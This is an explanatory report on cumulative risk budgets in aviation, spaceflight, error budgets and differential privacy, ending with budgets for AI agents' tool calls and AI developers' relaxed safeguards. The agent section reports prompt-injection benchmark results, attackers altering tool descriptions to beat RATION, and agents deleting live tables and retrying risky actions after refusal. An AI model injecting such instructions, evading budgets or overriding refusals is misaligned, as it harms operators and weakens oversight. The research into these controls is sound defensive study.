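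The master list accounts for the possibility of several faults at once. The FAA's standard preamble requires operators to consider how broken items interact, how they affect the crew's workload, and what would happen if something else failed during the flight. Many entries also limit which faults can be combined. For example, a list might let a twin-engined airliner fly with one engine's generator broken only if the generator on its auxiliary power unit (a small extra engine in the tail) runs throughout the flight, and with the auxiliary unit broken only if both engine generators work. A dispatcher could then accept either fault but not both.

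This catches the double waiver that a plain sum of charges misses, and it takes no arithmetic. But someone must anticipate the combination or notice it at the time. A list of 200 items has 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million possible groups of three, so written rules can cover only the obvious combinations. The rest depend on the judgement of dispatchers, mechanics and captains, who can refuse an aircraft that the list would permit.

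Rules about combining listed faults also depend on mechanics knowing what is broken. In August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 at Madrid returned from the runway because a temperature probe's heater was running on the ground, when it should have been off. The minimum equipment list allowed flight without the heater if the crew expected no icing, so mechanics disconnected it. The crew then attempted to take off without extending the flaps, the alarm that should have warned them did not sound, and 154 people died. Spanish investigators could not establish why the alarm failed, but one relay served both the heater and the alarm, and a fault in it could account for both problems. If so, the mechanics had deferred repair of a symptom, and no rule about combining listed faults would have helped, because they knew of only one.

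### What a deadline controls

Expiry dates keep exceptions from accumulating by limiting how long each one lasts. The average number of exceptions open at once equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the average time each stays open. If an airliner develops a deferrable fault every five days and the airline takes the full ten days allowed to repair each one, two faults are open on average. If there were no deadline and the airline made no repairs, 73 would be open after a year.

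The deadline doesn't limit how often new faults appear. An ageing aircraft with a new fault every day would have ten open on average, each within its deadline. A cumulative ceiling would close this gap, although a cap on the number of open items would close most of it with less effort.

Calendar deadlines also measure exposure only roughly. In ten days, a short-haul aircraft making six flights a day takes off sixty times with its fault, while a long-haul aircraft making one flight a day takes off ten times. If the fault matters mainly at take-off, the short-haul aircraft runs six times the risk under the same deadline. Category A entries can avoid this problem by stating the limit in flights.

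Deadlines also put pressure on mechanics, who may reset a device and sign off the fault, only for it to return the next day with a new deadline. Airlines therefore have to track repeated faults as well as open ones. Mechanics may also take a working part from another aircraft. The National Research Council found that swapping parts between shuttles had become common by the time of the Challenger accident, and that NASA's hazard analyses did not treat the extra removals and refittings as a source of failure. A swap removes the exception from one vehicle's record but adds a small, unrecorded risk to both vehicles.

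Expiry would have worked differently for the shuttle's waivers, because a broken generator can be repaired within days, while a valve with no backup needs a redesign. If NASA had grounded the fleet whenever a critical waiver turned ten years old, over 1,100 overdue waivers would have stopped it flying, and managers would probably have renewed them in bulk. A workable version would spread out the expiry dates. If each of the 3,233 waivers lasted five years, about 650 would come up for renewal each year, or 12 or 13 a week. Each renewal would need a current rationale, and a waiver that nobody was willing to defend would lapse.

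## What do privacy budgets and software error budgets show about spending an allowance?

Software companies and privacy researchers both use allowances that can run out, unlike airlines, which limit how long each fault stays open but do not count deferred faults against a shared allowance. An error budget limits how often an online service may fail, and a privacy budget limits how much a database may reveal about any one person. Engineers deduct a failure from the error budget after it happens, whereas each answer is deducted from the privacy budget before anyone sees it.

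### Forty-three minutes a month

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, work to an availability target for each service, such as 99.9%. The error budget is the remaining 0.1%. Google's *Availability Table* lists this allowance as 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Large services rarely fail everywhere at once, so Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes. With the same target, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

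Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a system in which product managers choose a reliability target, a monitoring system measures failures, and developers may release new versions as long as some budget remains. Nobody estimates the risk of a particular release. Google introduced the system because developers had an incentive to release quickly and reliability engineers had an incentive to resist change, so the balance could depend on who negotiated better. With a shared budget, developers who are close to the limit will ask for more testing themselves.

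Changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, according to Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, so releases are the obvious thing to stop when the budget runs out. Under his policy, a team that has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks halts all changes until the service is back within its target, except for security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults.

*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes a more lenient rule. In one scenario, half of a service's requests fail for an hour because another team released a faulty component. That equals 30 minutes of total failure, or about 70% of the month's budget. Routine errors use another 21.6 minutes, half the budget, so the service is 8.4 minutes over. Releases continue anyway because the other team has found and reversed the fault. Reliability engineers block releases only if the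 30-day budget is gone and nobody knows why, and they turn to executives when the 90-day budget is gone too. Tipton and Bramley say the policy deliberately favours development speed.

### Who may override the freeze?

In Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or the response. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) suggests giving product managers a "silver bullet", a very limited right to release one critical feature during a freeze. Using it counts as a failure, and the team has to investigate how the need arose. This is similar to escalation in a cumulative risk budget. Without these consequences, the override would soon become the normal way to release software.

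Teams can also change the limit. *Embracing Risk* allows a team that is struggling to launch features to loosen its target, and Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends loosening a target that a service misses while its customers remain satisfied. This is reasonable for a website, because the target only stands in for customer satisfaction. It would be a poor rule for a reactor, because the neighbours may be satisfied until an accident happens.

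Google also treats the reliability target as a maximum, because exceeding it comfortably wastes opportunities to add features or cut costs. A plant manager who thought the same way about core damage would use the whole risk allowance every year, and the ceiling would become the plant's normal level of risk.

### What happens when the budget refills

Some teams refill the budget on the first of each month, and others use a rolling window, such as the last 30 days. With a calendar month, a service could fail for 43 minutes on 30 June and another 43 on 1 July without overspending in either month. Hilton and colleagues point out that the consequences of an outage also depend on its date. A team that overspends on the first day is frozen for the whole month, while one that overspends on day 28 may not have to stop at all.

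With a rolling window, each failure counts against the budget for the same length of time. If a team is 20 minutes over, it waits until 20 minutes of old failures have dropped out of the window. Hilton and colleagues expect most teams to wait longer, until a fifth of the budget is available. *Implementing SLOs* recommends a rolling window of four weeks, which always contains the same number of weekends. Calendar windows are easier to fit into business planning. For services with targets above 99.99%, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends refilling the budget quarterly because the monthly allowance is so small (4.32 minutes at 99.99%).

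A freeze can also lead to more failures after it ends, if developers keep writing features during it and then release them all at once. Hilton and colleagues report that Google expects an unusually large number of failures in the week after a holiday freeze. If a plant refilled its risk budget every January, managers could cause a similar problem by holding back requests in December and submitting them together in the new year.

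### Charging after the harm

An error budget counts only failures that have occurred, so a reckless release that happens to work uses none of it. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of taking the service down for four hours. The expected loss is 2.4 minutes, but on average 99 out of 100 such releases use none of the budget, and the other uses 240 minutes, more than five months' allowance. This hardly matters for frequent, minor failures, because a careless team soon has many of them. When failures are rare and severe, a team may take reckless risks without using any of its budget until a disaster happens.

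Refilling the budget also assumes that people recover from the failures. A user who could not load a photo in March can load it in April. *Embracing Risk* contrasts a contacts app that fails to display profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. In the second case, Google considers it appropriate to shut the service down while engineers fix it, regardless of how much of the budget remains. Google engineers writing for USENIX, a computing association, later said that privacy breaches and data loss call for "error budgets of zero".

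Their article also describes an outage at Google. An automatic system there reduced a service's share of computing resources if the service used less than its share. In 2021 the system received wrong data about a critical service and calculated a share far below what the service needed. It delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified nobody. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. The service had worked normally during those weeks, so its error budget would not have revealed the problem. An estimate of risk made in advance, like those that reactor operators calculate, at least has a chance of detecting such a danger.

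### What one answer can reveal

Under a privacy budget, a data holder deducts an amount before releasing each answer, and that amount is a mathematical bound on how much the answer can reveal about any one person. Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask how many of its patients have a certain disease. If the answer is 130 the day before Ms Jones is admitted and 131 the day after, anyone who knows when she arrived can guess her diagnosis. The hospital can prevent this by adding random noise to each answer, so that adding or removing one patient makes little difference to what it reports.

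Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, makes "little difference" exact. Let M be the randomised procedure that answers questions, and let x and x′ be two databases that differ in one person's entry. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less the answer depends on any one person. δ is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails, and people set it to zero or a tiny value. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing Ms Jones's record can make any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely. If someone who knows every other record thinks there is a 50% chance that she has the disease, one answer can raise that to at most 52.5%.

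For a count of people, the hospital can do this by adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) of scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the reported count is off by 10 on average, which is a small error for a disease with 5,000 patients but a large one for a disease with 12.

The charge ε is an upper limit on what the answer can reveal, no matter how clever the reader is. Later calculations on the published answer cannot increase this charge, whereas a reactor operator may have to recalculate a charge when another piece of equipment fails.

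### Adding up a hundred answers

Suppose the hospital gives 100 answers at ε = 0.1 each. By the basic composition theorem, the ε values add up to 10. This is because the probability of a whole series of answers is the product of the probabilities of each, given those before it. Changing one person's record multiplies each of these probabilities by at most e^0.1, so it multiplies their product by at most (e^0.1)^100 = e^10.

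The waived safeguards described earlier in this report did more damage together than the sum of their separate charges. Under a privacy budget, the total privacy loss cannot exceed the sum of the charges, because each ε is a worst-case limit that holds whatever the earlier answers were.

The sum is often pessimistic, since it assumes that every answer points towards the truth about Ms Jones as strongly as possible. In fact the noise makes some answers point the wrong way, and they partly cancel. The advanced composition theorem, as Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state it, uses this to give a lower total for k answers:

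ε_total = ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)).

Here δ′ is an extra chance of failure that the hospital accepts in exchange for a smaller total. With 100 answers at ε = 0.1 and δ′ of one in a million, the first term is about 1.05 and the second about 5.26, so the total is about 6.3 instead of 10.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced composition (δ′ = 1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
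| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

Both totals are valid limits, so the hospital can use whichever is lower. Simple addition gives the lower total up to about 34 answers. With a ceiling of 10, simple addition allows 100 answers and the advanced theorem allows 216. The hospital can therefore more than double its allowance without changing its noise, provided it accepts a one-in-a-million risk.

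Even 6.3 is a weak guarantee. It lets the odds change by a factor of up to about 550, which could raise the 50% suspicion about Ms Jones to 99.8%. At 10, the factor is about 22,000.

### A questioner who adapts

Both theorems let a researcher choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, but they require the hospital to fix the number of questions and the ε of each one in advance. Real researchers do not work this way. A researcher might keep asking until an answer exceeds some threshold, without knowing beforehand how many questions that will take.

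Rogers and colleagues proved that simple addition still gives a valid bound when it is applied, after the researcher stops, to the charges actually made, but the advanced theorem does not. The advanced theorem relies on revealing and misleading answers partly cancelling out, and a researcher who can stop at any time can stop when the answers have not cancelled out. Similarly, a gambler tossing a fair coin is much more likely to be well ahead at some point in a hundred tosses than at the end of them.

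They proposed two tools for this problem:

- A privacy filter has a fixed ceiling. Before each answer it looks at the charges so far, including the one requested, and either allows the answer or halts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the privacy loss never passes the ceiling.
- A privacy odometer has no ceiling. It shows a running total that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is never below the true loss.

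A filter is the cumulative risk budget from the first section with automatic refusal and no escalation. An odometer must meet a harder requirement, since its reading has to be right whenever the researcher chooses to stop. Rogers and colleagues showed that an odometer must therefore sometimes give a slightly higher total than the advanced theorem would. Their filter matched the theorem's rate of growth but had larger constants. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) introduced a filter that matches the theorem, constants included.

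More precise accounting can make a filter less safe, however. A single ε discards much of the detail about what an answer reveals. Analysts can instead record a curve that shows, for each rate of false alarms, the lowest rate of misses possible when guessing about a person's data. Combining these curves gives the tightest total when the charges are fixed in advance, but a filter that halts when the combined curve crosses a limit can be unsafe when they are not.

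Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) showed in *f-Differential Privacy Filters* that this filter can fail. In their example, the questioner gets one answer and then chooses to receive either two moderately noisy answers or a very noisy answer followed by one with hardly any noise. Either continuation would stay within the budget if it were fixed in advance. But each reveals more than the other in some circumstances, and a questioner who uses the first answer to choose between them can learn more than the budget allows without the ledger showing any overspending. The example uses a standard technique for training machine-learning models on private data, so the flaw isn't confined to contrived cases.

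Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same result in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*. They also proved that the true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only slowly with the number of rounds. Simple addition remains safe against any questioner because its charges cap the privacy loss from every possible answer, so switching between options gains nothing.

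### How practice loosened the guarantee

The theorems do not determine how large the budget should be or whether it may be renewed. In June 2021 the US Census Bureau set the privacy budget for the 2020 census's redistricting data at ε = 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. Its test data from that April used 12.2. A higher budget means less noise in the figures, which states use to draw voting districts. But at 19.61 the theorem limits the change in the odds only to a factor of about 330 million, which is almost no limit.

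The figure is a worst case for what an attacker could learn, and the Bureau's noise probably protects people far better than that. But the Bureau used differential privacy to replace such judgements with a proof. At this ε, confidence in the protection has to come from other evidence, such as attempts to reconstruct people's records from the published tables.

Apple weakened its privacy guarantee by renewing the budget every day. Its devices add noise to data about how people use them before sending it to the company. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues examined the software and found that each item sent used 1 or 2 units of the budget. The total across four kinds of data, including emojis and new words, could reach 16 units a day. By simple addition, that permits a privacy loss of 480 over 30 days. Apple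 disputed the findings.

A privacy budget for facts that don't change should never refill, because refilling it doesn't erase what the recipient already knows. Someone's favourite emoji, for example, is likely to be the same on Tuesday as on Monday, so thirty noisy daily reports of it let the recipient average away much of the noise. A daily refill would be harmless if each day's data were unrelated to the last.

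### Which conditions can a safety budget meet?

A privacy budget works even against a questioner who is trying to beat it, because the charge for each answer is a proven worst case and the database records every answer it releases. Charging the proven worst case will be the hardest part to copy in a safety budget. In the earlier example, three safeguards each miss one threat in ten. The worst case for waiving one is that the other two are already gone, so the waiver raises the share of threats that get through from 0.1 to 1. Charging 0.9 against a ceiling of 0.02 would rule out every waiver. A hospital can add noise to its answers until the worst case is as small as it likes, but a plant has no equivalent way to shrink the worst case for a missing pump.

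Charges to a risk budget can be proven when something physically limits the harm. A tank that holds 50 kilograms of solvent cannot spill 60, so a site could keep a reliable budget in kilograms of solvent at risk. A reactor's charges are estimates from a model, and someone trying to fit as much as possible under the ceiling would look for exceptions whose risk the model underestimates, such as work in a pump room whose shared drain the flood model omits. The errors in the ledger would then mostly be underestimates.

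Complete records are easier to keep when every exception has to go through a single approval process. A permit system can do this for planned repairs, but it cannot record informal shortcuts like those at Texas City. Privacy budgets can also have incomplete records. If two hospitals hold the same patient's records and each allows a total ε of 1, the limit for someone who sees both sets of answers is 2, but neither hospital's ledger shows this.

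Safety budgets can refill more often than privacy budgets can. If a pump is out for a week and nothing goes wrong, that week's risk is over, and there is little reason to count it against next year's budget. A permanent change to a reactor is more like a published answer, and its risk should still count against the budget after a refill.

A safety organisation can also check the total before it grants a request, as the filter does and as nuclear plants do with calculated repair times. It can publish its ceiling, as the Census Bureau did with its limit of 19.61, and its refill rule. Outsiders learned of Apple's daily refill only when researchers reverse-engineered the software.

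## How could an AI agent's actions be charged to a budget?

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to do things such as pay a supplier, send an email or delete a file. If every tool call passes through one program, the operator has a complete record of what its agents did. Deciding how much risk to charge for each call is harder. If a company charged every payment at its worst case, the loss of the whole sum, it would soon use up its risk budget and have to stop making payments.

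Many controls on agents judge each action separately. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes scoring an action's risk from 0 to 100, with sample thresholds of below 30 for automatic approval and above 60 for human review. Under those thresholds, fifty actions that each scored 29 would all be approved automatically. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of an office purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases in one day would each stay within the first limit but together exceed the second.

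A daily spending limit works when all the actions are purchases. Agents also sign contracts, delete data and change live software, so a risk budget needs a common measure of harm. The budget also has to cover every action that can do lasting damage, whether or not a rule forbids it.

### Charging for what can't be undone

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) charges each action for the loss that would remain after the company had used every available refund, cancellation or backup. Cancelling a draft order leaves little or no loss, while signing a long-term contract may leave a large one.

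The company can't know in advance how much it will recover, so it charges a deliberately pessimistic estimate, the loss that 95% of such actions would not exceed. In the main example, a company recovers three quarters of an order's value on average, but the pessimistic estimate of the loss is 52% of the value. A $15,000 order is therefore charged at $7,800, although the average loss is $3,750. Leaked data and service failures may not convert sensibly into money, so the company could keep separate charges for them.

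The system depends on a program called the runtime, which sits beneath the agents and carries out their tool calls. Suppose an agent wants to place the $15,000 order:

1. The agent sends the request but has no say in the charge. The runtime works out what type of action it is from the tool and the form of the request. If it can't tell, it assumes the most expensive type that fits.
2. A pricing program calculates the charge of $7,800.
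3. The runtime checks the ledgers of the agent, of the workflow it belongs to and of the company that owns it. If the charge would take any of them past its ceiling, the runtime refuses the order or escalates it.
4. Otherwise it reserves $7,800 on all three ledgers and places the order.
5. It confirms the charge once the order has gone through, or releases it if someone cancels. Receipts later show how much the company really recovered, which helps correct future charges.

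The system has to check the remaining budget and reserve the requested amount in a single operation. Otherwise, if $10,000 remained and two agents each requested $7,800 at the same moment, both might pass the check and spend $15,600 in total.

Sometimes a connection fails and nobody knows whether the order went through. *Agent libOS* (2026), which uses similar reservations to ration computing resources, charges the maximum in such cases unless a better measurement exists. This rule seems sensible for risk too.

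### Fifty purchasing agents

The main test is a simulation of fifty purchasing agents. Each can place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders, and the company can tolerate losses of $250,000 a day. A supplier's price rise then gives all the agents the same good reason to buy. If each placed one order of the maximum size, they would commit $2.5 million and, after average recovery, lose $625,000.

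Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times. The probabilities they chose imply about 24 ordinary orders per run and about 125 more during the price rise, which lasts a twentieth of the time. With only the limits on individual agents, every order went ahead and the company exceeded its tolerance in every run, by 2.4 times on average. With the budget, the company stayed within it in all 300 runs, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.3% given the sample size.

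Losses under the budget averaged about $120,000, or 0.48 of the tolerance, because the charges were pessimistic. With a ceiling of $250,000 and a charge of 52% of each order's value, the ledger has room for about $481,000 of orders, and the company loses a quarter of that.

Without a shared budget, ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but two hundred exceeded it 9.7-fold and a thousand 48-fold. With one, losses stayed near 0.48 at every fleet size. The 48-fold figure assumes the company adds agents without raising its tolerance or tightening their individual limits, which a careful company would not do. But tighter individual limits are a poor substitute for a shared budget. If fifty agents split $250,000 evenly, each could charge only $5,000, too little for a $15,000 order even on a day when the other 49 buy nothing.

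Halting the fleet once losses reach the tolerance also works less well. In a run of 1,000 time steps, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the company learned of them instantly, and at 2.2 times when it learned of them 50 steps late. Like an error budget, this method counts harm only after it has happened.

Another alternative is a ceiling on the total face value of all orders. When some actions were refundable and others final, the budget let through 1.8 times as much value as this ceiling. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types of action were more alike.

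### The cost in refused work

With the ceiling set equal to the tolerance, the budget allowed all the ordinary orders before the price rise but only 14% of the orders during it. Those orders were reasonable responses to the price, so refusing most of them would cost a real company money. Halving the ceiling still let through 93% of ordinary orders. Doubling it allowed more buying during the price rise, but up to 33% of runs then exceeded the tolerance. An agent that fills the ledger at the doubled ceiling loses about 0.96 of the tolerance on average, so ordinary variation pushes many runs over.

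Delays are worst right after a burst, when the budget is exhausted and even routine orders have to wait for it to refill. One misbehaving workflow can also use up everyone's allowance. In one test, a well-behaved workflow got only 48% of its work through as a result. Capping each workflow at 60% of the company's ceiling raised that to 89%.

Refilling the budget creates a weakness similar to that of the reactor with twelve separate outages. When a harmful campaign spread its risk over three windows, a budget that refilled for each window let 72% of it through. A single ledger covering the whole period, with a ceiling of 1.5 times the tolerance, either blocked ordinary work or made no difference.

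### A separate account for approved spending

When the ledger reaches its ceiling, the runtime can escalate a request to someone with authority to approve a limited number of actions. If they approve it, they open a separate exception account and the runtime charges the action there, leaving the original ceiling unchanged.

Suppose the company's ledger stands at $246,000 against a ceiling of $250,000, and a manager approves an urgent order with a charge of $7,800. Raising the ceiling to $253,800 would make room for the order, but the next manager might treat the new ceiling as normal. If the charge goes to a separate exception account instead, the ordinary ledger stays at $246,000, and the exception account shows that someone chose to risk another $7,800. An auditor can then distinguish the risks that managers accepted from losses that the ledger failed to prevent.

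In the simulation, allowing up to fifty approvals per window restored work after the burst to 93% of its normal level and added $75,000 of approved exposure. If that exposure is measured on the same basis as the average loss on the ordinary ledger, the two total about $195,000, which is still within the tolerance. But the paper's measure of overspending leaves out approved losses, so someone has to add the two accounts together. Otherwise a company could approve far more than it can afford without the measure showing it. Fifty approvals at five minutes each would also take one person more than four hours.

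*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a budget for temporary permissions, such as access to a customer database. The budget drains while the agent holds them and refills over time, so the charge depends on duration, as it does for a reactor pump under repair. If the agent's owner approves a top-up, it goes into the same balance rather than a separate account, but it expires and the agent can use it only on approved resources for the same task. This gives tighter control over how the agent uses the extra allowance, while a separate account gives a clearer record of it. Helper agents share their parent's budget, so an agent can't gain allowance by creating more of them. Each repeated request also uses more of the budget than the last, even if the earlier ones were refused.

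### When the charges are wrong

The ledger guarantees that recorded charges stay under the ceiling, but actual losses can still exceed it if the charges are too low. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set every charge at half its true value, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance. Doubling the ceiling gave almost the same result, because halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget. When they set charges four times too high, only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead. Setting charges too high is still safer than setting them too low, because people quickly notice when most spending is blocked, whereas charges that are too low cause no trouble until the losses arrive.

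Agents may also try to get around the budget, especially if an attacker controls them. Splitting a large payment into small ones gained little, because the charge depends on the value at risk, not the number of payments. Mislabelling payments was more effective, and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance when the ledger recorded final payments as refundable. The runtime therefore assigns the payment type itself, but the budget then depends on the people who define and check the types.

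A shared cause can also make previously correct charges too low. In one test, the price rise also reduced average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if every supplier stopped accepting cancellations at once. The average loss on an order rose to 75% of its value while the charge stayed at 52%, and 59% of runs exceeded the tolerance. With a full ledger, losses exceed the tolerance once more than about 54% of the accepted spending comes from the burst.

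Raising the charges during the burst helps only if the runtime detects the burst almost immediately. In a burst of fifty time steps, a five-step delay still left 39% of runs over the tolerance, and a ten-step delay was no better than no detection. At 2.5 orders of $15,000 each per time step, the burst could fill an empty ledger in about 13 steps, so a slow detector reacts after most of the damage is done.

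### Losses that arrive together

Independent losses partly cancel, as the hospital's random noise did, so adding up pessimistic charges overstates their total. If n agents each have a loss with standard deviation σ, and every pair of losses has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With a hundred uncorrelated agents, the variation falls to a tenth of σ, but with a correlation of 0.25 it can't fall below half of σ, however many agents there are.

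AI agents' errors are often strongly correlated because many agents run on the same underlying model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that, under a standard class of risk measures, a fleet must be charged in full for a shock to its shared model, such as a bad update, however many agents it contains. Using different models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because agents that respond to one another can still herd. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, adds that correlated agents change the conditions they all respond to next, so their errors can compound.

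To check whether real agents behave alike, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one, testers had planted malicious instructions in material that agents with different tasks all read. On average, a planted instruction led to the same external action in 84% of the runs that encountered it, and the lowest figure was 48%. In the other, agents given the same task tended to take the same action, but this is weaker evidence because a task can have one correct action, such as issuing a refund that a customer is owed. Neither benchmark shows how often a fleet of agents doing ordinary, varied work would encounter a shared trigger.

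### Three other ways to keep a total

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies insurance methods to individual agent actions. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) limits how much an agent does during one task, to protect it from hidden malicious instructions. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a budget for military agents.

| Design | What it adds up | Who shares the total | At the ceiling | Evidence |
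|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and Bindschaedler | Loss after recovery | Agent, workflow and company | Refuse or escalate | Simulation; recorded runs to check correlation |
| Chen | Extra loss compared with a safe substitute | Agents working within one defined boundary, such as a customer's refunds | Use the substitute or escalate | Small live trial on a real database; replays and a simulator |
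| Du and colleagues | Actions, computing use and totals set by the user | One task | Block, or ask the agent to reconsider | Live agents in test environments |
| Sahoo | A score from 0 to 1 for each action | Each agent and the whole swarm | Pause for a human | Invented scenario |

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call their work a feasibility study, and Chen leaves a trial on a working commercial platform for the future.

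### Chen's insurance gate

Chen gives each risky type of action a safe substitute. If an agent proposes deleting a database table, the substitute is a log entry recording the proposal. For a large refund, it is a draft for a human to approve. The charge is a cautious estimate of how much more loss the action could cause than its substitute. If the charge doesn't fit in the remaining budget, the gate uses the substitute. The gate does not return the charge to the budget when an action turns out to be harmless.

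The method also limits the chance that total losses ever exceed total charges. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of this over fifty actions, each charge may have only a 0.1% chance of being too low, since the fifty chances add up to at most 5%. In the purchasing simulation, each charge has a 5% chance of being too low, so two or three in every fifty would be. Chen's guarantee still requires each estimate to be right given everything that has happened so far, and a sudden, unnoticed fall in recovery would invalidate the guarantee.

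Chen tested three AI models on a real database, with two clean-up tasks in which a mistake would destroy needed data. With a budget of 500 units, the gate prevented every loss in all 30 runs. But 500 units was too little for any of the risky actions, so in effect the gate banned them. A budget of 6,500 units could cover the charge of about 6,360 for deleting a table that was still in use. Two of the models deleted it in all five of their runs, and the third in two of five. The gate limits how much harm agents can do, but it cannot detect whether a particular deletion is a mistake.

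After a refusal, the models also made between 1.0 and 2.4 further risky proposals on average, depending on the model and the task. The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other. Raising the charge for repeated requests would discourage these further attempts.

A simulation of customer refunds better shows what the budget adds to a simple limit on each action. The simple limit let through about 75% of the activity, weighted by its importance, with an average loss of $287. The gate with a budget of 700 let through 77%, with an average loss of $147. The simulation had only five scenarios, and Chen chose the losses for each.

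The right ceiling also varies widely between uses. Allowing half of the weighted activity required a ceiling of 289 units for refunds and 6,457 for the database. Small changes to the ceiling can matter too. When Chen replayed 360 recorded database runs, raising it from 6,250 to 6,500 units increased the average loss from $227 to $947, because deletions then fit under it.

An earlier version of the gate charged nothing for small payments, so an agent could avoid any charge by splitting a large refund into small ones. The revised version adds up payments to the same customer and calculates the charge for the whole group before allowing any of them. Its ledger also prevents two agents from using the same allowance, but the experiments didn't test a large fleet sharing one budget.

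### RATION's limits for each task

Du and colleagues set limits without estimating losses. They take some limits from the user's request, such as "at most three emails", and others from records of similar tasks. If 95% of past tasks needed no more than 20 changes to data, for example, the software intervenes when an agent tries to make a 21st.

The software blocks actions that violate the user's own limits. For limits based on past tasks, it only asks the agent to reconsider, then multiplies the limit by 1.5. An allowance of 20 changes would rise to 101 after four interventions, so the baseline drifts and the agent can keep going without human approval. The drift ends with the task, and the paper suggests that products with a user present could ask that person to decide.

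In tests with live AI models, RATION reduced the success rate of attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded in 53.7% of runs without RATION and 1.4% with it. On DTap, a harder benchmark covering 14 fields, the rate fell from 38.7% to 16.5%. Under attack, agents protected by RATION also completed slightly more of their users' tasks than unprotected agents did.

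Most of this protection came from rules about single actions. When the controls were added one at a time, the running totals accounted for about a third of the reduction in successful attacks on AgentDyn and about 7% in the telecommunications part of DTap. These shares would probably change if the controls were added in a different order. On AgentDyn, the limits based on past tasks reduced successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4% but also lowered task completion under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%.

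Attackers who knew how RATION worked and could refine their attempts succeeded in up to 15.7% of runs on the telecommunications tasks, compared with 6.4% for the standard attacks. In every successful run, they had altered the tool descriptions given to the agent. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2%.

RATION keeps a separate total for each task, so it would not have stopped the fifty purchasing agents. Each could place one ordinary order and stay well within its limits.

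### Sahoo's budget for military agents

Sahoo proposes scoring each action from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (impossible to undo). The software adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a ceiling set by the commander, the agent must stop until a human authorises it to continue. The agent also has to show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use, so the commander can step in earlier.

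A swarm also has a collective budget. In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight surveillance drones have individual budgets of 5.0 and a shared budget of 25. Their individual budgets add up to 40, so the shared budget limits them to an average of about 3.1 each.

Another part of the proposal would restrict drones long before they reached these ceilings. Sahoo combines the share of the budget remaining with five other measures of human control, and the lowest of the six determines what the drones may do. Below 0.6, they can take only reversible actions and their budgets are frozen. A drone that has spent more than 2.0 of its 5.0 has less than 0.6 of its budget left, so it would already be restricted. Eight drones that each stopped at 2.0 would have spent 16 in total, so they would never reach the shared ceiling of 25. Sahoo says that the measures still need calibrating against real data.

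Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that simple addition suits a few agents under close human supervision, but not large fleets whose losses are linked. Even for a few agents, the scores need care, because ten actions scored at 0.1 use as much of the budget as one scored at 1. Sahoo gives sending the authorisation to release a weapon as an example of an action scored at 1. A commander would want a separate rule for that action, however much of the budget remained.

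## How could an AI developer keep an account of relaxed safeguards?

AI companies decide what their agents may do, and they also relax their own safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exempts some trusted users from the classifiers (screening programs) that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. It has also switched off cyber safeguards to test how well its models can hack. There are good reasons for such exceptions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are, in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

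Exemptions add up, as the chemical plant's fifty exceptions did. If each of 1,000 exempted users has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misuse in a year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 1%. Anthropic's documents describe fairly fully how it handles departures from its own safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish frameworks that set capability thresholds for separate kinds of risk.

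### What Anthropic adds up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. For each threat, such as help with making biological weapons, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards. It also gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. These reports resemble the nuclear industry's periodic safety reviews but are much more frequent.

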